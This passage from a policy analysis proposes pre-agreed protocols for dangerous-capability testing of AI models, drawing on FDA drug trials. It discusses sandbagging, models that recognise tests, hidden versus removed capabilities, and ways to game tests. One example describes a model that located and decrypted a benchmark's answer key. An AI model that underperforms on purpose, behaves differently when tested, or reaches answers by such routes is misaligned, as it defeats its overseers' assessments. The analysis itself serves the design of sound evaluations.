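The Forum's "couple of weeks" covers running the test, analysis and expert review. In the invented example, running and analysis take 16 days, which is slightly longer. But the Forum was summarising industry practice in April 2025, not timing particular tests, and it was mainly describing developers' own teams. An outside tester may need longer to get access and to agree on the results.

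More recently, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after saying that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability, though that interval covers more than testing. Part of OpenAI's work on Astra was designing a test to replace the benchmark it suspected had leaked. A tester might have had spare tasks ready, but OpenAI's replacement used recently disclosed software flaws, which nobody could have collected very far ahead.

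Tests may also take longer as models attempt longer tasks. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. Epoch and METR, which developed it together, let the models work alone for weeks at a time. A tester can run many attempts at once but has to wait for the longest one to finish.

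If running the tests and analyzing the results took 42 days instead of 16, the wait would be 64 days without an agreement and 48 with one. An agreement would still save 16 days, but that would be 25% of the wait instead of 42%.

### The chance of losing the saving

The parties may have to reopen the agreement after training ends. If the probability of this is *r*, and they then lose the whole saving, the expected saving is

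16 × (1 − r) days

A 10% chance of reopening reduces the expected saving to 14.4 days, a 25% chance to 12 days and a 50% chance to 8 days.

The FDA has withdrawn fewer than 1% of SPA agreements, but *r* would probably be much higher for AI. The Frontier Model Forum warns that evaluators often discover an experiment's limitations only when they run it. It therefore thinks preregistration is sometimes undesirable, even though preregistration stops evaluators from adjusting their criteria to fit the results.

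The formula is too pessimistic if the fault is small. If four of the 40 networks in the hacking test turn out to be broken, the tester can replace those four and keep the rest of the design. But it is too optimistic if the parties also spend time arguing over whether the agreement still applies. If that argument takes *c* days, the expected saving becomes

16 × (1 − r) − c × r days

If the argument takes ten days, the expected saving is 9.5 days with a 25% chance of reopening and 3 days with a 50% chance. If the chance is above about 62%, the developer would expect a faster release without an agreement.

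### Work on models that are never released

A tester that signs an agreement early, rather than waiting for the finished model, will sometimes design a test for a model that the developer abandons during training.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tester signs ten agreements in a year and spends 30 staff-days on each. Developers abandon four of the models, so 120 staff-days go to tests that nobody runs. If each of the other six agreements has a 25% chance of being reopened, together they save an expected 72 days of release time. The tester has spent 300 staff-days, but it would have done most of the work on the six released models anyway. The extra work is therefore closer to 120 staff-days, or about 1.7 staff-days for each day of release time saved.

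The tester could recover some of this by reusing the tasks for another model. If the developer only delays the model, the tester will still need the tasks, unless they have become too easy by then. A public body would still be doing extra work that mostly benefits the developer, so a government tester could charge developers for agreements, as the FDA collects user fees from drug companies.

Medicine provides some evidence of how often early advice leads to an approved product. *Adaptive designs in clinical trials* followed up 59 products whose sponsors had consulted the European Medicines Agency about adaptive trials, which are adjusted in response to early results, under rules set in advance. The researchers could trace only 31 of the trials. Of these, 30 had started recruiting, 23 had concluded and four had supported a marketing authorisation.

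The figure of four out of 59 probably understates the value of the advice. Some trials were still running, and the researchers could not trace 28. Advice can also be useful if it persuades a company to drop a poor trial. Still, an agency that advises early should expect to do a lot of work on products that never reach the market.

### What 16 days are worth in competition

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for a third as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, the last month Epoch's analysis covered. The median stay at the top was about 49 days. A 38-day wait is more than three-quarters of that, and a 22-day wait is a little under half.

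A shorter delay could decide whether a model ever holds the top score. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 with a score that Epoch puts at 153.4, the highest at the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overtook it 23 days later with 153.8. If Google had held Gemini 3 Pro for another 38 days, until 26 December, it would never have led. With a 22-day delay, it would have come out on 10 December and led for one day.

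But a lead on the index can mean very little. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for those two models overlap almost completely, at about 151 to 160 for both. Epoch also found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which is about 0.6 points in 16 days. Few customers would notice that difference, although a developer might still lose publicity or sales by releasing second. The lead can also change without a rival catching up, as it did when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro overtook its own GPT-5.4 Pro.

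Waiting for tests would affect competition only if some developers waited longer than others. A developer that agreed to a 22-day test while its rivals did none would fall behind them, so the 16-day saving might not persuade it to volunteer. Early agreements would be more attractive if testing were compulsory for all developers, because one with an agreement could release 16 days before an equally advanced rival without one.

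### Whether SPAs speed up drug development

A drug sponsor has to wait for its SPA review before it can start the trial. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year records 107 SPA requests in fiscal year 2024, including requests for animal and stability studies. The agency answered 102 of them within 45 days. Sponsors resubmitted 19 protocols, three of them twice, for a total of 22 resubmissions. If every round took the full 45 days, the average request would have spent about 54 days under review. With meetings and revisions, the process can take more than 120 days, according to a personal blog (Chaudhry, 2013).

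An AI developer could avoid most of this delay by negotiating while the model trains. But frequent updates leave less time for negotiation. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 and Opus 4.8 on 28 May, 42 days later. A 45-day review would not have fit between them, so the parties would have had to start before Opus 4.7 was released or use one protocol for both versions.

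The best available evidence on whether SPAs help is a comparison by Hay, Thomas, Craighead and colleagues (2014) in *Clinical development success rates for investigational drugs*. They used a commercial database of 4,451 drugs from 835 companies and followed each drug separately for every disease it was meant to treat. For the years 2003 to 2011, they calculated how often a drug moved from one stage of development to the next:

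| Stage | Drugs with an SPA | All drugs |
|---|---|---|
| From phase 3 to an application for approval | 60.0% of 110 | 60.1% of 975 |
| From application to approval | 80.0% of 45 | 83.2% of 659 |

The difference in approval rates is so small that two more approvals would have put the SPA drugs ahead. With only 45 SPA applications, the 95% confidence interval for their approval rate runs from about 66% to 89%, so the data are compatible with a moderate benefit, a moderate harm or no effect.

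The comparison is harder to interpret because trials with an SPA may differ from those without one. Hay and colleagues noted that SPA trials are often more complex and study diseases that researchers understand less well, so an SPA might have helped unusually risky drugs do about as well as the average. Companies that seek an SPA may also plan more carefully than others, which would make the procedure look better than it is. The comparison did not adjust for either possibility. It also covered only success rates, and there may be no study that compares development times with and without an SPA.

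Research on other FDA procedures shows that a simple comparison of times could be misleading. *FDA Facilitated Regulatory Pathways* examined programmes meant to speed up important drugs. The median time from the application to begin human trials to approval was 2,620 days for drugs in these programmes and 2,513 days for other drugs. The programmes probably did not slow the drugs down, since drugs that qualify for special treatment may be harder to develop. Times also varied between programmes, from 1,624 days for one combination of programmes to 3,757 for drugs that had only priority review. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times for FDA-Approved Novel Therapeutics* describes earlier findings on such programmes as inconsistent.

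In Hay and colleagues' data, among drugs that the FDA first refused and later approved, the first refusal delayed approval by an average of 15 months, or about 456 days. Roughly, then, a 45-day SPA review would save as much time as it takes if it reduced the chance of such a refusal by about ten percentage points. The 15-week process in the migraine example would have to reduce it by about 23 points.

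That standard is hard to meet. The FDA approved 57% of applications at the first attempt, so it initially refused 43%. Of the refusal letters for drugs it later approved, only 47% cited safety or efficacy, and 46% cited manufacturing or labelling, which an SPA does not cover. The calculation leaves out the larger benefit of avoiding a second phase 3 trial, which can take years. An AI test that goes wrong is much quicker to repeat, so a developer has less to gain from agreeing the test in advance.

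### The case against pre-approval

In May 2026 the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, published Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. Castro accepted that the cybersecurity risks were real but thought requiring government approval before a model's release was the wrong response. A pre-agreed protocol does not have to involve a licence, though some of his objections would still apply if a government used protocols within a licensing system.

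His main practical objection is delay. AI companies develop models in months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* similarly notes that drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models often "come and go in just 10-15 months". An early agreement answers part of this objection by moving test design and some of the argument into the training period. It would not shorten the remaining 22 days, and it would not help if negotiation took longer than training.

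Castro also objects that developers would not know what the government might demand. An early agreement would address this objection better than the one about delay, because the developer would know which results lead to release, restrictions or a hold. He favours more money for CAISI and voluntary testing with developers, which is compatible with a pre-agreed protocol. But he worries that the government, once it has access to AI companies' models, could use its contracts with them to impose conditions. To address that, a protocol would have to limit what the tester and other agencies may do with the results.

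He expects politics to influence approval decisions. His example is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, which he thinks would have gone differently if the government could easily have blocked the company's commercial releases. Written criteria would make it harder to hold back a model over an unrelated dispute. Officials could still apply pressure while negotiating the criteria, or refuse to sign the agreement.

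An early agreement cannot solve the problem of foreign competition. Castro argues that American companies would bear the burden of compliance while others continued to release models, including open-weight models that anyone can download. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. A 22-day wait would use up only part of that lead. The waits also would not add up across models, as long as the developer kept training its next model during the test.

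The objection is stronger when it concerns safety. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If a tester held back a model because of its hacking ability, an open-weight model with similar overall capabilities might appear about four months later. A hold could give defenders time to repair their systems, but it could not keep the ability from becoming publicly available for long.

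Castro thinks governments should work harder on those repairs, because attackers already exploit insecure software without advanced AI. Delaying a model can also delay its use in defence. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious software flaws disclosed by 21 organisations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos, and took this as a sign that AI was finding flaws in large numbers. A protocol could reduce the harm from waiting by giving vetted defenders access while testing continued. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers already run further assessments alongside a limited release.

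Castro objects on constitutional grounds that AI models are closer to speech and publishing than to medicines, and that American law has long rejected government approval before publication. Agreeing the test earlier would not remove the objection if the developer still needed permission to release the model. A voluntary protocol avoids most of the difficulty because the developer can release the model without signing.

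*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* adds that approval systems favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff. Early agreements could add to this advantage, since a start-up would have to negotiate a technical contract before it had a product to sell. A tester could reduce the burden by publishing a standard protocol that small developers could adopt without negotiating.

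## Training to a known test, and keeping test tasks secret

If a developer and a tester agree on a test before training ends, the developer has months to fit its model to that test. The argument against early agreement has four premises:

1. The developer knows what the test contains.
2. It can still change the model after signing.
3. It gains from a pass, which lets it release the model sooner or with fewer restrictions.
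4. The test covers only a sample of the dangerous things the model might do.

When all four are true, the developer can change the model's results on the sample without reducing the rest of the danger. This is training to the test, and it doesn't require bad faith. If managers tell a team that the model can't ship until it breaks into fewer than five networks, the team will try whatever lowers the count, and some of the changes that lower it won't reduce the danger outside the test.

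A drug sponsor also knows its protocol, gains if the trial succeeds and tests only a sample of patients. It can choose a favourable design, for instance by admitting only the patients most likely to respond. But it can't adjust the tablet so that it prevents migraines only in the last four weeks of the trial. If it changes the molecule, it has a new drug and must start again. The FDA can therefore discuss every detail of a trial with the sponsor without making the result less informative. Its experience with SPAs is little guide to testing a product that the maker can keep adjusting until it passes.

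### How a developer could lower the score

Most research on gamed AI tests concerns scores that are too high, because developers want to do well on ordinary benchmarks. When a low score clears a model, the main risk is narrow suppression, where the model fails the tasks in the test but can still do similar tasks outside it.

The crudest way to train to a known test is to use its tasks as training data. When this happens by accident, it raises the score, as OpenAI suspected had happened with ExploitBench, and makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer that wanted a low score could instead train the model to refuse the tasks or get them wrong.

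Public tasks easily get into training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined a benchmark of 500 programming problems drawn from real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the project's code, and it passes if its fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. The projects and the fixes that human programmers wrote are public. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each problem over 15 turns, varying the approach to elicit memorized material. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task.

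GPT-5.2 also solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model recalled in its reasoning the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels it "Flawed". None of this shows that a developer cheated, because training on public code exposes a model to public fixes.

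Developers can't reliably filter test tasks out of their data either. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites research showing that paraphrased tasks get past filters that match exact wording, and that models can pick up test material from datasets derived from a benchmark. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the usual training measurements can't distinguish contamination from real improvement. Detecting contamination takes an outside check, such as withheld variants of the tasks or new tasks written after the developer has collected its data. A tester looking for narrow suppression would probably need the same kind of check.

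A developer can also train a model on the skill a test measures without using any of the test's tasks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. For the same amount of training computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, about 100,000 examples for MMLU and 600,000 for mathematics. Both gaps shrank to half a point, so the newer models' lead probably came only from more practice with that kind of question.

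Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard such practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Their remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same practice tasks before testing it. In a hacking test, this could help a model whose developer had steered it away from hacking catch up with the others. But *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that results on reasoning tasks can depend heavily on the choice of practice data, and that in specialised fields this data would have to be written by experts, at considerable cost. The parties would therefore need to agree on the practice set as well as the test.

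The developer also chooses which checkpoint to submit. Suppose it has five, each with a 15% chance of breaking into any given network (the numbers are invented), and a model passes if it breaks into fewer than five of 40. A single checkpoint has about a 26% chance of passing. If the developer can test all five and submit the best result, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

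1 − (1 − 0.26)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 78%

If the tester runs the chosen checkpoint again, the new score won't reflect the luck that got it chosen. But the developer could still use the known tasks to find the checkpoint that does worst on those particular tasks. *BAITBENCH* treats repeated use of the same held-out tasks as another form of contamination, because each score reveals a little about them.

Finally, the developer benefits if the tester underestimates what the model can do. Even after the parties have agreed on the test harness, the developer can train the model to work best with the developer's own tools, perhaps for ordinary commercial reasons. An attacker using those tools would then get more out of the model than the tester did.

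### Evaluation awareness

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software that detected the official laboratory test, using signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The test was easy to detect because its procedure was public and followed a fixed pattern. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on roads with measuring equipment on board.

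Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

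Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself, because the question prompts it to look for a test. They also cite evidence that models raise the subject unprompted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the rate at which the model voiced awareness of a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. In other research they cite, similar reasoning emerged in OpenAI's o3 from reinforcement learning aimed only at improving its capabilities. The true rate of awareness could be higher than the voiced rate, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

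Recognising a test doesn't always change how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. An alignment assessment examines how a model tends to behave, so a model that behaves well only when it detects a test can easily make the assessment worthless. To undermine a hacking test, the model would have to recognise the test and also be inclined to do badly on it.

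An early agreement could make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested. If a tester always uses the same network layout and opening instructions, and the developer trains the model on examples of them, the model gets practice at telling a test from real use. The tester could vary the layout and instructions, and could measure how recognisable its tasks are using the method of Li and colleagues, who recommend publishing that measurement alongside the test results.

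Building tests from real conversations is the closest equivalent to testing a car on the road. OpenAI researchers proposed removing the last reply from a real conversation and having the new model write another. Li and colleagues found that this doesn't fully disguise where the conversation came from. Even after they replaced the last nine messages, whether other models took the conversation for a test still depended partly on which model had written the original.

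### Removing a capability or hiding it

A developer can train its model to do badly at hacking without gaming the test. If the training removes the ability, the model is safer and deserves to pass. The tester has to find out whether the training did that or only made the ability harder to draw out.

Much of the evidence comes from biology, where researchers use multiple-choice questions about background knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous expertise. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tried eight methods of unlearning, which aims to make a trained model lose its knowledge of a subject. Their model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, originally answered 70% of the questions correctly. After unlearning, it scored between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then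 tried to recover the knowledge, first through the model's inputs and then by altering the model itself. The table gives the results for the original model and four of the methods:

| Model | Score before any attack | After the best attack through inputs | After the best attack on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
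| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Seven of the eight methods ended up between 57% and 71%. Tamper Attack Resistance was the most resistant, but it had impaired the model's fluency. A tester who tried only different inputs might have concluded that Representation Rerouting had removed the knowledge, when it had mostly hidden it. Che and colleagues found that as few as 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) notes that even a little training on harmless, unrelated material can restore the knowledge.

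Filtering the training data seems much more durable, because the model never learns the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For the strictest version, they used a list of terms associated with the sensitive subject to remove 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods could withstand.

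Later work supports this. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which undoing filtering took orders of magnitude more computation than undoing other safeguards. In *DETER* (2026), researchers actively suppressed a subject during pretraining, which made it harder to relearn than filtering alone did. They measured this by counting how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

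That kind of measurement would suit a pre-agreed protocol. The parties could specify how much fine-tuning the tester may do and require the model's hacking score to stay below the limit afterwards. A model that never learned the skill is a useful comparison. If restoring the ability takes as much training as teaching it to that model from scratch, the developer has removed it for practical purposes.

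How much fine-tuning a model should withstand depends on how the developer will release it. Attackers usually can't alter a model that runs only on the developer's servers, so suppression that resists clever prompts may be enough unless someone steals the weights or the developer sells a fine-tuning service. If the developer publishes the weights, anybody can fine-tune the model as Che and colleagues did.

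The tester should also give the model the information and tools an attacker would have. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might after a web search. None of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such information in the prompt. Hacking could also be harder to filter out than specialised biology, since much of it relies on ordinary programming knowledge that customers want the model to have.

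A developer can also reverse its own filtering by training the missing content back in. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could do this fairly efficiently, although it would still be expensive for an attacker. This is another reason for a pass to apply to one particular file of weights. A developer can have legitimate reasons to keep two versions, though. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes a technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the network, which the developer can remove before release. The developer could then offer the complete model to vetted users and the reduced one to everyone else. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cautioned that the technique's effect on general ability was still unknown.

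Fine-tuning also helps against deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them. Training brought out the hidden ability reliably, while better prompts did not. But training sometimes also raised the scores of models that had hidden nothing, so a higher score after training is poor evidence that a model was sandbagging. This matters less for a release decision, because the tester can apply the pass criterion to the higher score whatever caused the increase.

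### Sealing the tasks

To plan its release, the developer needs to know the rules of the test but not the tasks. The two sides could agree on the method, domains, scoring rules and pass criteria, while the tester keeps the tasks secret until testing ends, or permanently. After its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended privately written tasks, which take more resources but are less likely to end up in training data.

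A developer that knew only the domains and wanted a low score would have to make the model worse at everything the tester might plausibly ask. If it managed this, and the change survived fine-tuning, it would have come close to actually removing the capability.

Suppose the tester writes a bank of 600 hacking tasks (again, the numbers are invented). It chooses 120 at random and gives them to the developer, which can use them to learn the format, check that the harness works with its model, and report mistakes. The other 480 stay secret. Once the model is finished, the tester draws 120 of them at random for the test.

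Neither side should be able to influence which test tasks are drawn. The developer could first submit the digital fingerprint of the final weights. At an agreed later time, a public random-number service would publish a number, and the tester would feed it into a selection program that both sides had already inspected. The tester could not pick the tasks it thinks the model is best at, and the developer could not change the model after learning which tasks it will face.

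A large bank also limits the damage from a small leak. Suppose the model can solve 25% of the tasks, or about 30 of the 120 drawn, but the developer has secretly obtained 48 of the 480 sealed tasks and trained the model to fail them. About 12 of those would appear in the draw. The model would otherwise have solved about 3 of them, so its expected score would fall only to 27. If the developer had obtained half the bank, the expected score would fall to 15.

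### Proving that the tester fixed the tasks early

Sealed tasks require the developer to trust the tester. After seeing early results, the tester might add harder or easier tasks and claim they had been in the bank all along. A cryptographic commitment prevents this without revealing the tasks.

The tester would use a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, while a change of one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 string. The procedure would have four steps:

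1. For each task, the tester puts the instructions, the answer and the scoring rules in a file, and adds a long random number so that nobody can identify the task by hashing guesses.
2. The tester calculates the hash of each file and gives the developer the list of 600 hashes when they sign the agreement.
3. After the test, the tester shows the files for the tasks it used to the developer, or to an auditor whom both sides trust.
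4. The developer or auditor calculates the hashes again and checks that they are on the list.

Each task has its own hash, so the tester can reveal one task without revealing the rest. The commitment proves that the tester wrote the tasks before signing and has not changed them since, but not that the tasks are good or that nobody has leaked them. If a task stops working because its software is out of date, the tester has to replace the task openly and add a new hash to the list.

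Tasks fixed a year before the test may also prove too easy. The parties could instead agree on a rule for choosing some of the tasks later, such as "the first 20 serious flaws in web browsers disclosed after the developer stops collecting training data". OpenAI used recently disclosed browser flaws in this way when it tested GPT-6 Astra. Neither side could know these tasks when signing, so there would be nothing to leak.

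Sealed tasks cover only the dangers their writers thought of, so the tester would still need to spend some of its staff hours, perhaps a fifth, on open-ended testing. The parties would have to decide in advance what a finding from this testing can lead to. The developer could ignore findings that have no effect on release, but it would gain little certainty from signing if a finding could overturn any pass. As a compromise, a worrying finding could lead to a second draw of sealed tasks in that area, with its own pass criterion.

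### Checking for gaming

By comparing a model's scores on disclosed and sealed tasks, the tester can check whether the developer has trained to the test. Suppose the finished model tries 120 tasks of each kind and solves 12 of the disclosed tasks (10%) and 30 of the sealed tasks (25%), a gap of 15 percentage points.

To find out whether chance could explain this, the tester first combines the two sets. The model solved 42 of 240 tasks, or 17.5%. The tester then divides the gap by its standard error, the amount by which such a gap would typically vary if the true rates were equal:

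z = (0.25 − 0.10) ÷ √[0.175 × 0.825 × (1/120 + 1/120)] ≈ 3.1

If the model were equally good at both kinds of task, chance would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about twice in a thousand tests. The 95% confidence interval for the true gap is about 6 to 24 points.

The calculation assumes that the two sets are equally difficult. Selecting both at random from one bank makes this likely, and the tester can check it with an older model that finished training before anyone disclosed the tasks. If the older model solves 24 of the disclosed tasks and 26 of the sealed ones, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain a gap of 12 against 30.

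The calculation also treats the tasks as independent. If many of them use the same software, the model will tend to solve or fail those together, and the real uncertainty is larger. Doubling the variance would reduce *z* to about 2.2, which is much weaker evidence. The check can also miss moderate gaming. With 12 disclosed and 18 sealed tasks solved, *z* is only about 1.2, and at these rates a true five-point gap would need roughly 340 tasks of each kind to reach the usual significance threshold.

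A large gap doesn't show that the developer meant to deceive anyone, because it might have used the disclosed tasks to teach the model what to refuse and expected the lesson to carry over to other tasks. Whatever the developer's intent, the tester should apply the pass criterion to the sealed score. If the model did much better on the disclosed tasks instead, the likely cause would be ordinary contamination, and the disclosed score would overstate the danger.

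The check can't detect a model that does badly whenever it recognises a test, because the model would score low on both sets, with no gap between them. The tester could look for this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on practice tasks and running the sealed tasks again. The parties could agree in advance how large a rise in score after fine-tuning, or how large a gap between the two sets, would lead to further testing.

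### The costs of secrecy

Sealed tasks are hardest to keep secret from the developer. If the model runs on the developer's servers during the test, every task passes through the developer's systems. A contract can forbid the developer from recording the tasks, but the tester may have no way to check. Running the model on the tester's secure computers would avoid this, but the developer would have to hand over the model's weights, its most valuable files. Without either protection, the tester should assume that the developer knows each task once the model has attempted it. At 120 tasks per test, the 480 sealed tasks would last four tests.

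The model may also find the answers itself. Claude Opus 4.6 did this on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require difficult web searches. According to The Decoder, the model identified the benchmark and found that the encrypted answers were online, with the password in public code. It then found a copy that its tools could open and wrote a program to decrypt all the answers.

Anthropic later found 11 unintended solutions in the version of the test that used several copies of the model at once. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still answered eight correctly, so its published score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. But a model being tested for hacking might be good at breaking into places where a tester stores answers, so the tester should keep the task bank off any machine the model can reach.

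Secrecy also makes it harder to find faulty tasks. OpenAI audited the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the problems, was a hidden test that required one way of writing the fix. One such test rejected any solution that didn't include a function with a specific name, which wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

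OpenAI had chosen these problems because models struggled with them, so the other 362 are probably better, but the faulty ones still make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. The faults remained even though three experts had checked every problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024, and the industry had used it for 18 months. Far fewer people would see a sealed bank, so its faults would probably be harder to find.

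In a dangerous-capability evaluation, tasks that reject correct solutions make the model look safer than it is. If 16% of the tasks rejected every correct solution, a model that should solve 30 of 120 would score about 25. Other faults raise the score. On the biology benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues used, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. They could discover this because researchers had access to the questions.

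The 120 disclosed tasks are a random sample of the bank, so if reviewers find faults in six of them, the tester can expect about 5% of the sealed tasks to be faulty too. But the developer has little reason to report tasks that wrongly mark its model as failing, so the tester needs its own reviewers. These reviewers could start, as OpenAI did, with the tasks that strong models repeatedly fail.

A developer also can't easily contest a result on tasks it hasn't seen. A drug sponsor, by contrast, holds all its trial data and can reanalyse them if the FDA disagrees. In the invented test, the developer would want to dispute only the 30 sealed tasks that its model solved, because only those count against it. The tester could disclose those 30, with the full record of the model's attempts, and keep the other 90 sealed. Or an independent reviewer could examine all 120 in confidence. That would keep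 them all usable in later tests, but the developer would have to accept the reviewer's judgement. If some tasks are faulty, the tester can drop them and recalculate the score, unless there are so many that the parties have to reopen the agreement.

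## When an agreement may be reopened

In October 2013 the FDA withdrew its SPA agreement with the drug company Amarin, even though Amarin's trial had met the agreed endpoint. The dispute that followed is a useful guide to the reopening terms an AI agreement should include.

### Amarin's trial of Vascepa

Amarin's drug Vascepa, made from fish oil, lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. People with high triglycerides have more heart attacks and strokes, and the FDA had approved earlier drugs on the assumption that lowering triglycerides would reduce that risk. It approved Vascepa in July 2012 for people with very high levels (at least 500 mg per decilitre), mainly to prevent inflammation of the pancreas.

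Amarin also wanted to sell Vascepa to the much larger group of people with triglyceride levels between 200 and 499 who were already taking statins, the standard cholesterol-lowering drugs. It tested this use in a trial called ANCHOR, whose primary endpoint was the change in triglycerides, a surrogate for the real aim of preventing heart attacks and strokes. The FDA also required Amarin to start a second trial, REDUCE-IT, that would count heart attacks and strokes directly, and to enrol at least half of its patients before applying for approval based on ANCHOR.

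Meanwhile, three large trials tested other drugs that lower triglycerides in patients taking statins. ACCORD-Lipid tested fenofibrate, and AIM-HIGH and HPS2-THRIVE tested forms of niacin. None of these drugs significantly reduced heart attacks and strokes. The two main accounts of the case are Amarin's *Complaint* in a 2015 lawsuit against the FDA and a sworn statement by a senior FDA official, *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh* (2015). They agree on the order of events:

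| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2009 | Amarin and the FDA sign the SPA agreement for ANCHOR |
| March 2010 | ACCORD-Lipid reports no significant benefit |
| May 2010 | Amarin and the FDA amend the agreement |
| April 2011 | ANCHOR meets its endpoint |
| December 2011 | AIM-HIGH reports no benefit |
| 21 February 2013 | Amarin applies for approval of the new use |
| 9 March 2013 | HPS2-THRIVE reports no benefit |
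| 16 October 2013 | An FDA advisory committee votes 9 to 2 against approval before REDUCE-IT is complete |
| 29 October 2013 | The FDA withdraws the agreement |
| September 2014 | The FDA rejects Amarin's last appeal |
| 27 April 2015 | The FDA refuses to approve the new use |

The new use might have covered about 20% of the US population, according to NEJM's *FDA Advisory Panel* (2013). The committee accepted that Vascepa lowered triglycerides but doubted that this would prevent heart attacks. BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013) reported that the FDA then told Amarin it no longer considered a change in triglycerides enough to "establish the effectiveness" of such a drug. Amarin's shares fell 15% in early after-hours trading. They fell another 24% in January 2014, when the FDA division refused to reinstate the agreement, according to BioCentury's *FDA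 declines to reinstate Vascepa SPA* (2014).

Amarin appealed to more senior officials. The FDA's Office of New Drugs rejected one appeal on procedural grounds, according to FDAnews' *FDA Rejects Amarin’s Appeal on Vascepa ANCHOR SPA*. It later considered the case and upheld the withdrawal, as Amarin announced on 12 September 2014. The process took nearly a year. The final refusal cited new data, "including reevaluation and improved understanding of the relevant scientific knowledge". The FDA's 2018 guidance uses almost the same phrase as a general reason to question an agreement.

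### A broken bargain, or an exception that worked

Amarin argued that the FDA had broken their agreement. In 2009 nobody had shown that lowering triglycerides prevents heart attacks in these patients. The FDA knew this, which is why it wanted REDUCE-IT under way, but it still accepted lower triglycerides as a surrogate. Four years later it withdrew the agreement because that proof was still missing. Both sides also had the ACCORD-Lipid results when they amended the agreement in May 2010.

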